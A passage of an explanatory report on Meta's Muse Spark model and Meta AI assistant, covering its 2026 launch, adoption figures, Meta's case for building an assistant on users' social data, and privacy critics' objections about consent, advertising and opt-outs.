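# Muse Spark, Meta's Social Media Data and the Dispute over Privacy

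## Muse Spark, Meta AI and the April 2026 launch

Muse Spark is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and images to respond to what people type, say or show it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads, released it on April 8, 2026, and began using it that day to run its chat assistant, Meta AI. Meta presented the release as a step toward "personal superintelligence", its name for a highly capable assistant with information about each user's life and aims.

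Some rival assistants were stronger in April 2026, but their makers lack Meta's store of posts, photos and friendships, which Meta made central to its pitch. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), ends with the prospect of an AI that "truly understands your world because it is built on it". Reporters and privacy groups asked what personal data the assistant uses, who had agreed to that use, and where the data goes.

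Meta's April text mentions privacy only once, in a sentence about safeguards that the company will continue to build. Its general privacy policy is broad. According to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026), Meta may use any data that people share with it to train future AI systems and to decide which advertisements those people see. Axios also pointed to the Meta AI app's Incognito Mode, which processes chats in a secure environment.

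### The model, the assistant and the other products called Muse

Muse Spark was the first public model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division Meta formed in the summer of 2025. Fortune (2026) traced the lab's creation to the failure of Llama 4, Meta's previous model. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead the new lab.

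Muse Spark was also a break with the Llama family, as Ars Technica pointed out in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta had let anyone download Llama and run it on their own machines. Muse Spark is proprietary, though Meta hopes to open-source later versions. This matters for privacy as well as for developers, because a person who runs Llama at home need not send Meta anything, whereas a question to Meta AI has to pass through Meta's service.

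*Life After Llama*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, describes Muse Spark as a reasoning model that takes in images as well as text, uses outside tools and can coordinate several agents at once. Fortune reported that at launch it scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, slightly behind the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. It came first on HealthBench Hard, a test of answers to medical questions, with 42.8%. Meta conceded that the model was weak at coding and long unsupervised tasks. The health result is the one relevant to privacy, because people who want a good answer about their health tend to supply the details.

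Muse Spark is the model that generates replies for Meta AI, the assistant people talk to. Meta offers the assistant in a standalone app, on meta.ai, and inside Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, WhatsApp and Threads. Meta can change the model without changing the assistant's name, and it has updated Muse Spark more than once since April.

The product called just "Muse" is a separate personal agent that Meta launched on September 8, 2026. *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download* (Revell, 2026) reported that it can send emails and book travel by itself. Muse Image is Meta's picture generator from July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that people were angry that month about Meta image tools that used public Instagram photos.

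In October, Meta released a stronger model than Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the new model as keeping track of what matters to the user. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* said it would soon power the Muse agent, starting with subscribers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it the company's first frontier model, which suggests that he did not consider Muse Spark one.

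### What Meta offered on April 8

Most of the announcement is about making Meta AI better at ordinary requests. Users could choose an Instant mode for quick answers or a Thinking mode for harder problems. Meta AI could split a job among several subagents. For a family trip to Florida, one would draft the itinerary, another would compare Orlando with the Keys, and a third would look for things to do with children. Meta AI could also rank the snacks in a photo of an airport shelf by protein, or build a small website or game from a description. Meta had worked with physicians on health answers, including some that involve images and charts.

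None of this requires anything from a social network. The user supplies the photo or the question, as with any other chatbot. (A photo or a health question may still be very personal, and what Meta does with it afterwards is part of the dispute.)

Two features did use social media content. In shopping mode, Meta AI suggested what to wear, how to style a room or what to buy for somebody. Meta said that this mode drew on styling ideas and "brand storytelling" already on its apps and showed ideas from creators and communities that people followed. The other feature covered places and trends. Users who asked about a location could tap it to see public posts by locals, and those who asked what people were talking about would get an answer that included material from community posts. Public posts are those that anyone may view under the account's settings.

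Meta's announcement described the features loosely. It summed up the posts about places and trends as "context from your people", but a stranger's public post about a restaurant does not come from the user's people in any usual sense. The line about creators whom people "already follow" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Meta AI personalizes its suggestions by checking which accounts a user follows, or only that it suggests creators who have a following. Taken literally, the slogans suggest an assistant that reads friends' posts, but the features Meta described are closer to a search engine for public posts.

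At launch, the upgraded assistant, with its two modes, was to run wherever the Meta AI app and meta.ai were already available. The new features were "starting to roll out" in the app and on the website in the United States, so some American users probably had to wait for them. Meta said the features would reach more countries, its other apps and its AI glasses in the coming weeks. Among outside companies, only selected partners got access to the model, through a private preview.

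Meta gave no date for the most ambitious part of its plans, which was to have Reels (its short videos), photos and posts "woven directly into your answers", with credit to the people who made them. In the April version, posts about a place or trend appeared next to the conversation, where a user could see that they were somebody's posts. Once the assistant works a post into its own answer, the user needs the credit line to know whose it was. Some later accounts of the launch don't distinguish the promised feature from the released product, so it is worth checking which one a given complaint is about.

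On May 12 Meta began adding Muse Spark to Meta AI in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads, and started a gradual rollout on its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses in the United States and Canada. The same update added spoken conversation to the Meta AI app and let shopping mode search nearby Facebook Marketplace listings and the public content of a chosen brand or creator.

### The download surge and what came after

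*Meta Challenges AI Giants With Launch of Muse Spark Reasoning Model*, an article on Techstrong.ai, cites data from the app-tracking firm Appfigures showing that Meta AI climbed from 57th to 5th place on Apple's App Store within 24 hours of the launch. Sensor Tower, a competitor of Appfigures, estimated that the app had about 46,000 downloads on Apple devices in the United States on April 8, 87% more than the day before.

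Both results sound larger than they are. A chart position only compares an app with others on the same chart, and the 87% rise was from a low base. Sensor Tower's estimate implies roughly 25,000 US downloads on April 7, so the launch added about 21,000. InternetUA's *Застосунок Meta Muse посів друге місце в App Store США* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites Sensor Tower figures showing that the Meta AI app had 108,000 US downloads at its debut in 2025 and Threads had more than 4.3 million on its first day. Muse Spark therefore brought in fewer than half as many people on its first day as the app's debut did.

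Despite the surge, Meta AI still trailed the leading chatbots in downloads. Ariel (2026), in *AI Took Three of the Top Ten App Download Spots in April*, estimated that ChatGPT and Gemini each had more than 15 million App Store downloads worldwide in April, and that Claude had 10.9 million, or about 360,000 a day. Meta AI did not reach the worldwide top ten.

The increase in Meta AI's downloads lasted more than a day. Mobidictum (2026) reported that downloads rose 48.8% for April as a whole. If that compares April with March, and daily downloads in the week before the launch matched March's average, then downloads after April 8 must have averaged about two-thirds above that rate.

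Not everyone who downloads the app wants a chatbot, which complicates the download figures further. The app was originally called Meta View. Appfigures' *Meta Finally Joined the AI Race, Taking on ChatGPT and Grok* reports that it already had 2.5 million downloads when Meta renamed it in the spring of 2025, and estimates 788,000 more in the first five days under the new name. Meta's store description, reproduced by Similarweb, still calls it the required companion app for managing the company's AI glasses, so some of the downloads came from people who needed it for their glasses. These downloads raise the baseline but probably do not explain the jump on April 8, because the glasses did not yet run Muse Spark.

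The app did better over the summer than expected from its April numbers. The July edition of *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), the analytics firm Apptopia's monthly brief on US chatbot apps, included Meta AI because it had become the fourth-biggest. In the August edition, Blacker (2026) put its share of daily users in July at 18%, or about 2 million Americans a day, up from 15% in June. The September edition (Apptopia, 2026) ranked Meta AI second behind ChatGPT, with 17.7% of daily users in August against 17.2% for Gemini. Meta AI gained users that month, while most of its competitors lost them.

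People do not seem very attached to Meta AI. In July, users spent about 9.5 minutes a day in the app, by far the lowest figure of any app in the comparison, against about 22 minutes in ChatGPT. Its churn rate, the share of users who stop using it, rose to 53% in August. Apptopia also warned against treating second place as a ranking of the products themselves, since many people use Gemini without its mobile app.

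The same warning applies even more strongly to Meta AI. Meta has claimed a billion monthly users for the assistant, and Epoch AI judged in *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* that its presence inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram probably explains that number. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that Meta's family of apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026. The 2 million Americans in a standalone app are a very small group by comparison, even allowing for the difference between a US figure and a global one.

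The April surge is decent evidence that a new model made people curious, but it doesn't reliably show how many people the privacy questions affect. People who download the Meta AI app have at least decided to try an AI assistant. Since May, people who open WhatsApp or Instagram to message a friend have been able to find the same model behind a search bar or in a group chat, without installing anything. Someone whose public post appears next to a stranger's question may never have used Meta AI.

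### Sequence of events

- **January 2025:** Meta announces that Meta AI will remember details from chats and use Facebook and Instagram account information to personalize its answers.
- **Spring 2025:** Meta renames the Meta View app and relaunches it as the Meta AI app.
- **June 2025:** Meta buys its stake in Scale AI and recruits Wang to lead its superintelligence effort.
- **December 2025:** Meta starts to use people's conversations with its AI features in choosing the posts and advertisements they see.
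- **April 8, 2026:** Meta releases Muse Spark in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai.
- **May 12, 2026:** Meta begins to extend the model to its other apps and its glasses.
- **July 2026:** Meta releases Muse Image and, on July 9, Muse Spark 1.1.
- **August 2026:** the Meta AI app overtakes Gemini's in daily US users.
- **September 2026:** Meta launches the Muse agent on September 8 and updates Muse Spark to version 1.3.
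- **October 12, 2026:** Meta releases Muse Wonder.
- **October 21, 2026:** Zuckerberg tells analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up Muse accounts.

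## Meta's case for an assistant built on people's social lives

Meta argues that an AI assistant can help people more if it draws on what they already do and share on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Zuckerberg and his colleagues made this case in pieces, in product announcements, essays and calls with investors between January 2025 and August 2026. At its strongest, it has five premises:

1. An assistant is more useful the more information it has about a person's circumstances. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant*, from January 2025, gives the example of a vegan who asks for breakfast ideas and gets an omelette. If Meta AI stores the correction, the vegan need not repeat it the next day.
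2. People have already put much of this information on Meta's apps. Users of a new chatbot have to explain where they live, whether they have children and what they enjoy. Somebody with an old Facebook account has probably done a good part of that already.
3. Suggestions from people one follows, or from locals who know a place, are worth more than anonymous web pages. Meta did not put it so bluntly in April 2026, but this is the reason for showing a local's post to someone who asks about a neighborhood.
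4. Users keep control through settings. They can, for instance, delete what Meta AI has stored about them.
5. A free service can bring this help to billions of people. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, his manifesto of August 2026, Zuckerberg pointed out that extra tutoring now goes to students whose parents can pay for it.

If all five are true, Meta is better placed than its competitors to build a good assistant, and people would miss out if it didn't use the data.

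In Meta's best example, a parent asks for something fun to do with the family at the weekend. Meta AI uses the home location from the parent's Facebook profile, the reels of country singers that the parent has recently watched, and a stored note about a partner and two young children. It then suggests tickets for a country show at the local arena and a table for brunch. An assistant without those records would have to ask several questions first, and many people would give up before answering them.

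The example is persuasive, but it doesn't fit the second premise very well. The parent entered the location in a profile and mentioned the family in a chat. The taste in music came from Meta's record of what the parent watched, which people don't usually think of as sharing. The example doesn't draw on any friend's post or recommendation.

Some journalists with no stake in Meta accept parts of the argument. Chedraoui (2026), in *Meta's Secret Weapon in the AI Race?*, described the company's troves of personal data as its one major edge over competitors, though an edge for Meta need not benefit its users. Fried (2026), in *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy*, came closer to the first premise when she wrote that a personal agent is "essentially useless" unless people feel they can trust it with their email, finances and health data.

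But an assistant needs the right personal records for each task, and a social network holds only some of them. People don't post their email or bank records on Instagram. Google's Gemini Spark agent drafts emails and manages calendars, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*. A calendar is probably better context for planning a working week than a list of the accounts somebody follows.

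### From a personalized chatbot to personal superintelligence

In January 2025, before it spoke of superintelligence, Meta aimed to make Meta AI "one of the most personalized" assistants ever created, and it began using account information for that purpose in the United States and Canada. Users could delete memories but could not opt out of the wider personalization because, Meta said, the best experiences are personalized.

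That is a stronger reason to turn the feature on for most people than to deny an off switch to somebody who would happily accept a more generic answer. If personalization is as good as Meta believes, few people would use the switch, so offering it would do the company little harm.

On Meta's July 30, 2025 earnings call, Zuckerberg defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Pours Billions Into AI While Reality Labs Bleeds Cash*. He explained the "personal" part in a short letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on a dole. Meta, he wrote, would give it to individuals and let them choose how to use it. He said the most useful kind would be one that "knows us deeply" and understands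 people's goals.

In the letter, Zuckerberg expected the personal context to come from devices such as glasses, which would see and hear what their wearers do throughout the day. He did not mention posts or friends' recommendations, or name any of Meta's social apps. He did not mention privacy either, though he acknowledged that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns".

Six months later he made the social data central to his case. On January 28, according to the transcript of Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), he spoke of AI that understands "our history, our interests, our content, and our relationships". He said that much of an agent's value lies in the context it can see, so Meta could offer a uniquely personal experience. He was talking to investors who wanted to know what Meta would get for its spending on AI, so he naturally presented people's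 data as an advantage over competitors. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, added that Meta planned to find the most relevant content across its platform and include it in the assistant's responses.

Meta turned this idea into a slogan when it launched Muse Spark in April. Zuckerberg called the Muse models the "first milestone" toward putting personal superintelligence in everyone's hands, in a Threads post quoted in *Meta Introduces Muse Spark to Strengthen AI Across Its Products* (Roche, 2026). Meta described the future of its assistant as rooted in "the relationships and context already at the center of your life".

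The meaning of the term had loosened by then. In the April announcement, personal superintelligence is an assistant that can help anyone with what matters most to them. A good assistant could meet that description without surpassing human intelligence in anything. (Zuckerberg went back to "beyond human capacity" in August.)

Three weeks after the launch, he changed Meta's goal again. According to Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), an assistant was no longer enough, and Meta wanted to deliver agents that understand a person's goals and work on them day and night. He said there were few existing agents he would want to give to his mother. He also intended to use the new models in Facebook, Instagram and advertising. Meta would develop a "first-principles understanding of what you care about" rather than rely only on statistical patterns in who engages with what. Under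 this plan, a better understanding of a person would improve the feed and the choice of advertisements as well as the agent's help.

Zuckerberg did not mention privacy in his opening remarks on the January or April call, but he did on July 29. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he pointed to incognito mode, where even Meta cannot see the conversation, and said that strong privacy and security would be "a fundamental part" of the coming agents. In the same remarks, he reported that Meta's advertising systems now used more of a person's organic activity, meaning what people do on the apps apart from advertisements.

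Zuckerberg had also made a political argument in a Wall Street Journal op-ed the day before the call. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes his view that the defining question is who will have access to superintelligence. He expanded the op-ed into the manifesto of August 10.

The manifesto describes an agent that works around the clock on a person's health, finances, relationships and home. Zuckerberg's own agent monitors his sleep, watches him train, and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. He wrote that people should have a "fully private mode" for such agents, in which neither Meta nor any other provider could see their information or grant access to it. He compared this with WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a chat read its messages. He also redefined alignment, which usually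 means getting an AI system to act as people intend. For Meta, it would mean that an agent shares its user's goals and values rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits.

### What changed between the texts

The expected source of the personal information changed twice. In July 2025 it was mainly what glasses would see and hear. In the first months of 2026 it was what people had done on Meta's apps, and by August it was "all of your personal content", a phrase that doesn't specify the sources. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* found no mention of Facebook, Instagram, Threads or Messenger in the letter. WhatsApp appears twice, both times as a comparison for encryption. Four months earlier Meta had presented several of those apps as the foundation of the assistant. Their omission shows that Zuckerberg no longer thought they were the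 best way to sell the idea, though it doesn't mean that Meta stopped using them.

The move from assistants to agents probably explains much of this. Meta already held the posts it wanted to show in April. An agent that books travel or keeps track of money needs access to email, calendars and accounts on other companies' services, which people must choose to share. Zuckerberg wrote in August that people will not adopt agents they don't trust with sensitive details, and Fried explained Meta's new interest in privacy the same way. This commercial motive may make the promise more credible, since Meta would lose business by breaking it.

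However, the promise concerns only personal agents, and a person may not be using the private "mode". In late September, over two weeks after the Muse agent came out, Fried reported that the option to lock Meta out was still to come. Some of Muse's privacy protections also did not apply to people who used Meta AI through Facebook, Instagram or the Meta AI app. The April slogan and the August promise are therefore about different products, so the promise does not answer complaints about the slogan.

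Meta's plans for making money from the assistant also changed. In April Zuckerberg described Meta's usual formula of reaching billions of people first and making money once a product has scale. Li mentioned commissions and a premium version as possibilities. The manifesto describes free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. In September Zuckerberg said he expected to profit from Muse over time through a small fee on transactions. If that works, the agent will not depend on advertising as Facebook does, and Meta will have one less reason to look at what people tell the agent.

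The manifesto's main argument, about the balance of power, is also new in this form. Zuckerberg argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He applied the same reasoning to business and computer security, and concluded that the safest course is to distribute superintelligence widely.

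This is an argument for access to AI, and it doesn't support using social data. Somebody could have a superintelligent lawyer without letting it read their Instagram history. Zuckerberg also promised that Meta would resume releasing open-source models, which people could run without sending Meta any data, as they can with Llama. The case for building an assistant on people's social lives still depends on the first four premises.

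### Which premises can be tested

Meta could test the first premise by answering the same questions with and without a person's information, then asking that person to judge the answers without knowing which was which. Its public evidence is much weaker. Li said in January 2026 that personalized responses had raised engagement in early tests, but Meta gave no figures, and engagement is a poor measure of usefulness. People may spend longer with an assistant because it helps them, because they enjoy talking to it, or because its first answer was wrong.

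Meta's later figures are larger but less relevant. The company reported a double-digit percentage rise in sessions per user after it launched Muse Spark, and said that by July 60% more people were using the assistant each day than before the rebuild. Both increases came after Meta replaced the whole model, so they can't show what personalization contributed.

A good test would also compare different kinds of information. For suggesting breakfast, one sentence from somebody saying they are vegan is probably more useful than ten years of their photos. Beyond the first few facts, more information may add little. If so, an assistant could get most of the benefit from what people choose to tell it.

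The second premise mixes a fact with a judgment. Meta can look up what it holds about a person. Whether the person has "shared" it in the relevant sense is harder to determine. Someone who posts a picture for friends has shared it with them, but hasn't necessarily offered it as material for an assistant.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what the user asks. A local's opinion of a restaurant may well be better than a generic web page, and researchers could check this by asking diners afterwards. For the right dose of a medicine, an official page is better than a friend's advice. It also depends on taste, since some people want to buy what those they follow are buying and others would rather not.

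Whether settings exist, whether people can find them and whether they work are factual questions, but how much control is enough is a value judgment. Meta offered no opt-out in January 2025, which counts against the fourth premise as a description of its practice at that time, though not against a better version of the product.

Meta's fifth premise is its strongest. Li told analysts in July that the company's distribution would give it the chance to serve AI products to all its users, whether or not its models were the best available. This is plausible, because those people already have the apps. But the number of users doesn't show whether having such an assistant is good for them.

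Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion needs a sixth premise, that the help justifies using the information, including information about people who never asked for an assistant. In Meta's weekend example, Meta AI stores the fact that a parent has a partner and two young children because the parent mentioned it. Meta could measure how much the family enjoyed the concert, but it would still have to judge whether their enjoyment justified keeping the information.

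Some people reject the goal itself. Sherry Turkle, the founding director of MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, objected to the manifesto's baking scene when she spoke to Osmonbekov. She asked what the AI was doing that a loving father couldn't do, and said that Zuckerberg wanted to delegate things that other people savor. A fully private mode would not address her objection, which is not about who can see the data.

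## The critics' case

Most of Meta's critics object to what the company does with people's information. Few share Turkle's objection or mind a father asking for help with a cake. At its strongest, their argument is that people gave Meta this information for one purpose and the company now uses it for another. They add that people tell a chatbot far more than they reveal by clicking, and that a company that depends on advertising has a reason to collect more than the task needs. They also argue that the privacy settings don't amount to consent, because few people find them, and that Meta's record gives people little reason to trust its promises.

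No single critic has made the whole argument, and much of it predates Muse Spark. It combines complaints about the Meta AI app in May 2025, Meta's use of chats for advertising that October, Muse Image in July 2026 and the Muse agent that autumn. Some of the details are out of date because Meta has since changed its products. For example, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler found no temporary mode in the Meta AI app in 2025 that would keep a conversation out of his history, but the app now has Incognito Mode.

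### Information given to friends

In August 2026 nearly 40 organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Consumer Federation of America, wrote to Zuckerberg. They argued in Public Citizen's *Meta Must Put Consent Before AI Data Collection* (2026) that sharing photographs with friends is not "blanket permission" for a company to turn those photographs into commercial training data.

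Critics argue that permission to use something for one purpose does not extend to others. Someone who gives a neighbor a key to water the plants has not agreed to let the neighbor hold a party in the house. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar argument about Muse Image in the Washington Examiner's *Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts* (2026). He said it should have been opt-in, meaning off until the person agrees, because it was a new use of photos that people had been posting for years.

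This argument works well for posts that people limited to friends, and for Meta's records of what they watch. It is weaker for public posts, the kind Meta's April features displayed, because strangers could always read them. The letter to Zuckerberg was also mainly about training and people's likenesses. Someone might be happy for Meta AI to link to their restaurant review but still object to Meta training a model on it.

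### What people tell a chatbot

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thinks chatbot conversations give Meta a different kind of information. She told Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, that Meta's systems used to track whom people connected with and what their communities were doing, but now people tell the company things directly. She said they do so under an "illusion of privacy" because the chatbot seems to be a neutral listener.

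The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit in Washington, and 35 other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, to stop Meta from using chats for advertising. According to EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta’s Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025), the chats often include details about health, mental health and relationships. In the University of Sydney's *Meta's new AI chatbot is yet another tool for harvesting data* (2025), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, cited research that found people are as likely to share intimate information with a chatbot as with another human.

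A chatbot can also guess things that people do not tell it. Fowler reported that when Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology mentioned baby bottles to Meta AI, it then treated her as a parent. Someone buying a gift might mention baby bottles too. Bogen worried that an assistant would steer people using information they would not want it to use.

People have typed their health worries into search engines for decades, but a search box doesn't ask follow-up questions, and Meta never ran a major search engine. Bender also feared that the chatbot would nudge people into revealing things that help advertisers, but this was a prediction. Gal similarly imagined a chatbot that mentions an energy drink brand in its advice without saying it is an advertisement, but he conceded in May 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone using Meta AI for manipulation.

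### A company that sells advertising

The critics expect Meta to collect too much data because it earns money from what it knows about people. The trade publication R&D World cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that Meta will take in $243.46 billion from advertising in 2026. That is about $67 for each daily user of Meta's apps. If chats made the advertisements 1% more valuable, Meta would take in another $2.4 billion a year.

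Bender saw a second incentive, to keep people talking whether or not it helps them. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports told Fowler that AI-powered personalized advertising is "inherently adversarial", since an agent should work for its user and not try to manipulate them for somebody else. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* raises a similar concern about surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set each customer's price.

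Meta had an incentive to use chats to choose ads, and it began doing so in December 2025. It gave a mild example, in which a person who asks about a family vacation may see hotel ads. The critics' case is harder to make about the Muse agent, because Meta plans to make its money there from transaction fees and paid tiers, which Fried put at $20 and $100 a month. The transaction fees would still give Meta a reason to encourage purchases.

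### Settings that few people find

Ben Winters, who directs work on AI and data privacy at the Consumer Federation of America, told Fowler in 2025 that Meta AI's disclosures and privacy choices were "laughably bad". Fowler's experience supports that criticism. After he deleted details the app had saved about him, a warning said that the original chat remained in his history and that Meta AI could still use it, so he had to find and delete the chat as well.

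Kraczon and Sherman's *Good Luck Opting Out* (2026), an audit for EPIC, examined the opt-out processes of 38 companies, including 15 data brokers and four social media companies. Under an opt-out, a company's use of data continues until the person objects. The audit found at least eight manipulative patterns, such as confusing language and pre-ticked boxes. Meta is named under two of them. A news report excerpted in EPIC's *AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers* (2026) names Meta among the companies that failed to link clearly to their opt-out forms. Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Meta Make it Hard for Users to Stop Data Sales* lists it among about a dozen companies that required people to log in or pay for a subscription before opting out. Having to log in is a much greater obstacle for someone who has no account but thinks Meta holds their data than for a Facebook user.

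However, the audit covered the sale and sharing of personal data, not the settings inside Meta AI. It also recorded what companies had built rather than how many people got through it. Kraczon and Sherman cite an experiment in which people shown mildly manipulative designs were more than twice as likely as a control group to sign up for a dubious service. That makes it plausible that few people find or use Meta AI's settings, but none of these critics gives a figure.

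Roytburg reported that when Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use chats for advertising, people who objected had no setting to prevent it and could only stop using Meta AI. Users' friends and relatives have even less say. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) and Wilkins's *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (2026) reported that the Muse agent keeps files on them too.

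### Meta's record

Outsiders can't see what happens on Meta's servers, so they have to judge its promises partly by how it has behaved. Gal pointed to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. In *Can Meta be trusted with user data to power its AI agents?*, Hutchinson (2026) listed past accusations that Meta had misused data and called the list incomplete. Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant quoted in ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), cited the same history as his reason for not trusting the company with the access Muse requires.

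Some of the case against Meta rests on accusations rather than findings, but regulators have also obtained orders and settlements against the company. Meta dates its reform to 2019, and its *Privacy Progress* reports that over 3,000 employees focus mainly on privacy. This figure measures effort more than results. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) objected in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that Meta was meanwhile handing the risk assessment of new products to AI.

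Fried concluded that Meta can close the trust gap only with a new track record. If so, good conduct with the Muse agent should eventually count in Meta's favor, though the critics have not said how many years of it they would want.

### Transparency and control

Meta's general reply has hardly changed since May 2025, when its spokesman Thomas Richards told Fowler that the company had offered people valuable personalization for decades. "We provide transparency and control throughout," he said.

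Meta has a fair point on transparency, since it announced the advertising change about eleven weeks before the change took effect. Christy Harris, a privacy manager at Meta, said the company wanted to be "super transparent" about the change even if people assumed it was already happening. But someone who suspects that a company uses their chats has not agreed to it, and Meta offered no way to refuse.

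Meta gives people more control over the Muse agent than it gave over the app that Winters criticized. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), people can choose which services the agent can reach, tell it to forget things, and opt out of having their interactions used to train Meta's models. Meta also promises not to share their conversations with its advertising systems.

The critics answer that all these controls leave users to protect their own privacy. Training, for instance, is on by default. In EPIC's *Each Facebook User is Monitored by Thousands of Companies*, its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, said many people would not have the time or knowledge to use earlier Facebook settings. Kraczon and Sherman went further, concluding that people cannot effectively protect their privacy through opt-outs. If they are right, better settings will do little, and any remedy has to bind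 the company.

### Critics who refuse and critics who set conditions

Some critics would refuse to trade personal data for AI assistance on any terms Meta is likely to offer. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, argues that people gain nothing when they become more productive by handing their messages, contacts and calendar to a corporate AI system, according to TNW's summary of her view in *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. She was talking about AI agents in general. Her objection might not apply to an assistant that ran entirely on its user's own computer, which Meta does not sell.

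Calli Schroeder, who directs EPIC's work on AI and human rights, can sound equally uncompromising. She said of the Meta AI app, "Anytime 'personalized' is used in a description that means surveillance" (EPIC, 2025). Taken literally, this would rule out every personalized assistant, which seems too broad. If an assistant remembers that its user is vegan and nobody else can read the note, "surveillance" is an odd word for it. She was more precise in her next sentence, where she said that the company tracks information about individuals and uses it to target them.

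EPIC published Schroeder's analysis of the Muse agent, *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, in October 2026. She shares the suspicion that the product is a way to gather as much personal data as possible. She also objects to the word "agent". In software it means a program that breaks a request into steps and uses other apps and websites to carry them out, but people may take it to mean that the program has a duty to act in their best interest. She writes that it has no such duty today.

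Other critics would accept an assistant under certain conditions. Gal wrote that AI assistants are not inherently harmful, and preferred companies funded by subscriptions. The Consumer Federation of America has drafted a model law, *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, whose summary stresses that it would not outlaw chatbots. The groups that wrote to Zuckerberg wanted people to opt in before Meta used their identity or experiences for AI.

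The simplest condition is opt-in consent. Another is separation from advertising. Meta says the Muse agent already meets that condition, while Meta AI does not.

**Data minimization** means that a company collects, uses and keeps only the personal data it needs to do what the person asked. Unlike consent, it limits the company regardless of what the user clicked, which is why Kraczon and Sherman want states to write it into law. In Meta's example of the family weekend, the assistant needs a location and perhaps the children's ages. It probably doesn't need a list of the reels a parent watched, and it has no need to keep any of this data for years. But somebody has to define the task. Finding a concert requires very little data, while almost all data becomes necessary if the task is to be an assistant that "knows us deeply".

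A **duty of loyalty** is a legal obligation to put another person's interests ahead of one's own when they conflict, as a trustee must. Fowler asked whether a chatbot would recommend a restaurant because he would like it or because the restaurant had paid. Under this duty, payment could not decide the recommendation. Brookman's remark about agents makes the same point without the legal term. Zuckerberg's August promise of an agent that shares its user's goals comes close to it, though a manifesto does not create a legal duty. Loyalty would not stop Meta from holding a lot of data, since a loyal doctor also knows a great deal about a patient. It also would not protect the user's friends, because an agent loyal to its user might still keep detailed notes on everyone else.

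### The disputed questions

Meta and its critics disagree on five questions:

1. Which posts, chats and account details does Meta AI use, and where do they go afterwards?
2. If anyone may view a post, may Meta also use it in an AI assistant's answers?
3. Do people know what they are agreeing to, and can they realistically refuse?
4. When Meta AI recommends a product, does it serve the buyer, or Meta and the seller?
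5. Is it enough to isolate and encrypt people's data, or would part of the objection remain even if Meta could not read it?

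## What data the assistant uses and where it goes

When people argue about whether Meta AI "uses" somebody's data, they often mean different things by the word. Meta uses data for the assistant in four ways, and the same sentence or photo can go through more than one of them:

- **Retrieval** means looking up posts or records while answering. If a stranger asks about a neighborhood and Meta AI shows them somebody's public review of a café, it has retrieved the review.
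- **Personalization** means changing an answer according to what Meta knows about the person asking. Somebody who watches a lot of coffee videos may get more cafés among their suggestions.
- **Training** means using data to adjust the model itself. The café review becomes one of a vast number of examples of how people write about food.
- **The return flow** goes from the assistant to the rest of Meta. After a chat about espresso machines, a person may see more coffee videos on Instagram and an advertisement for a grinder.

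A deleted review should stop turning up in the assistant's answers, but deleting it does not change a model that Meta has already trained on it.

### Looking up public posts

When somebody asks about a place or a trend, Meta AI searches public posts on Meta's apps and picks a few that match. It can show those posts beside the conversation or pass their text to Muse Spark, which uses it to write an answer. None of this changes the model. Meta has not explained how the assistant chooses which posts to use.

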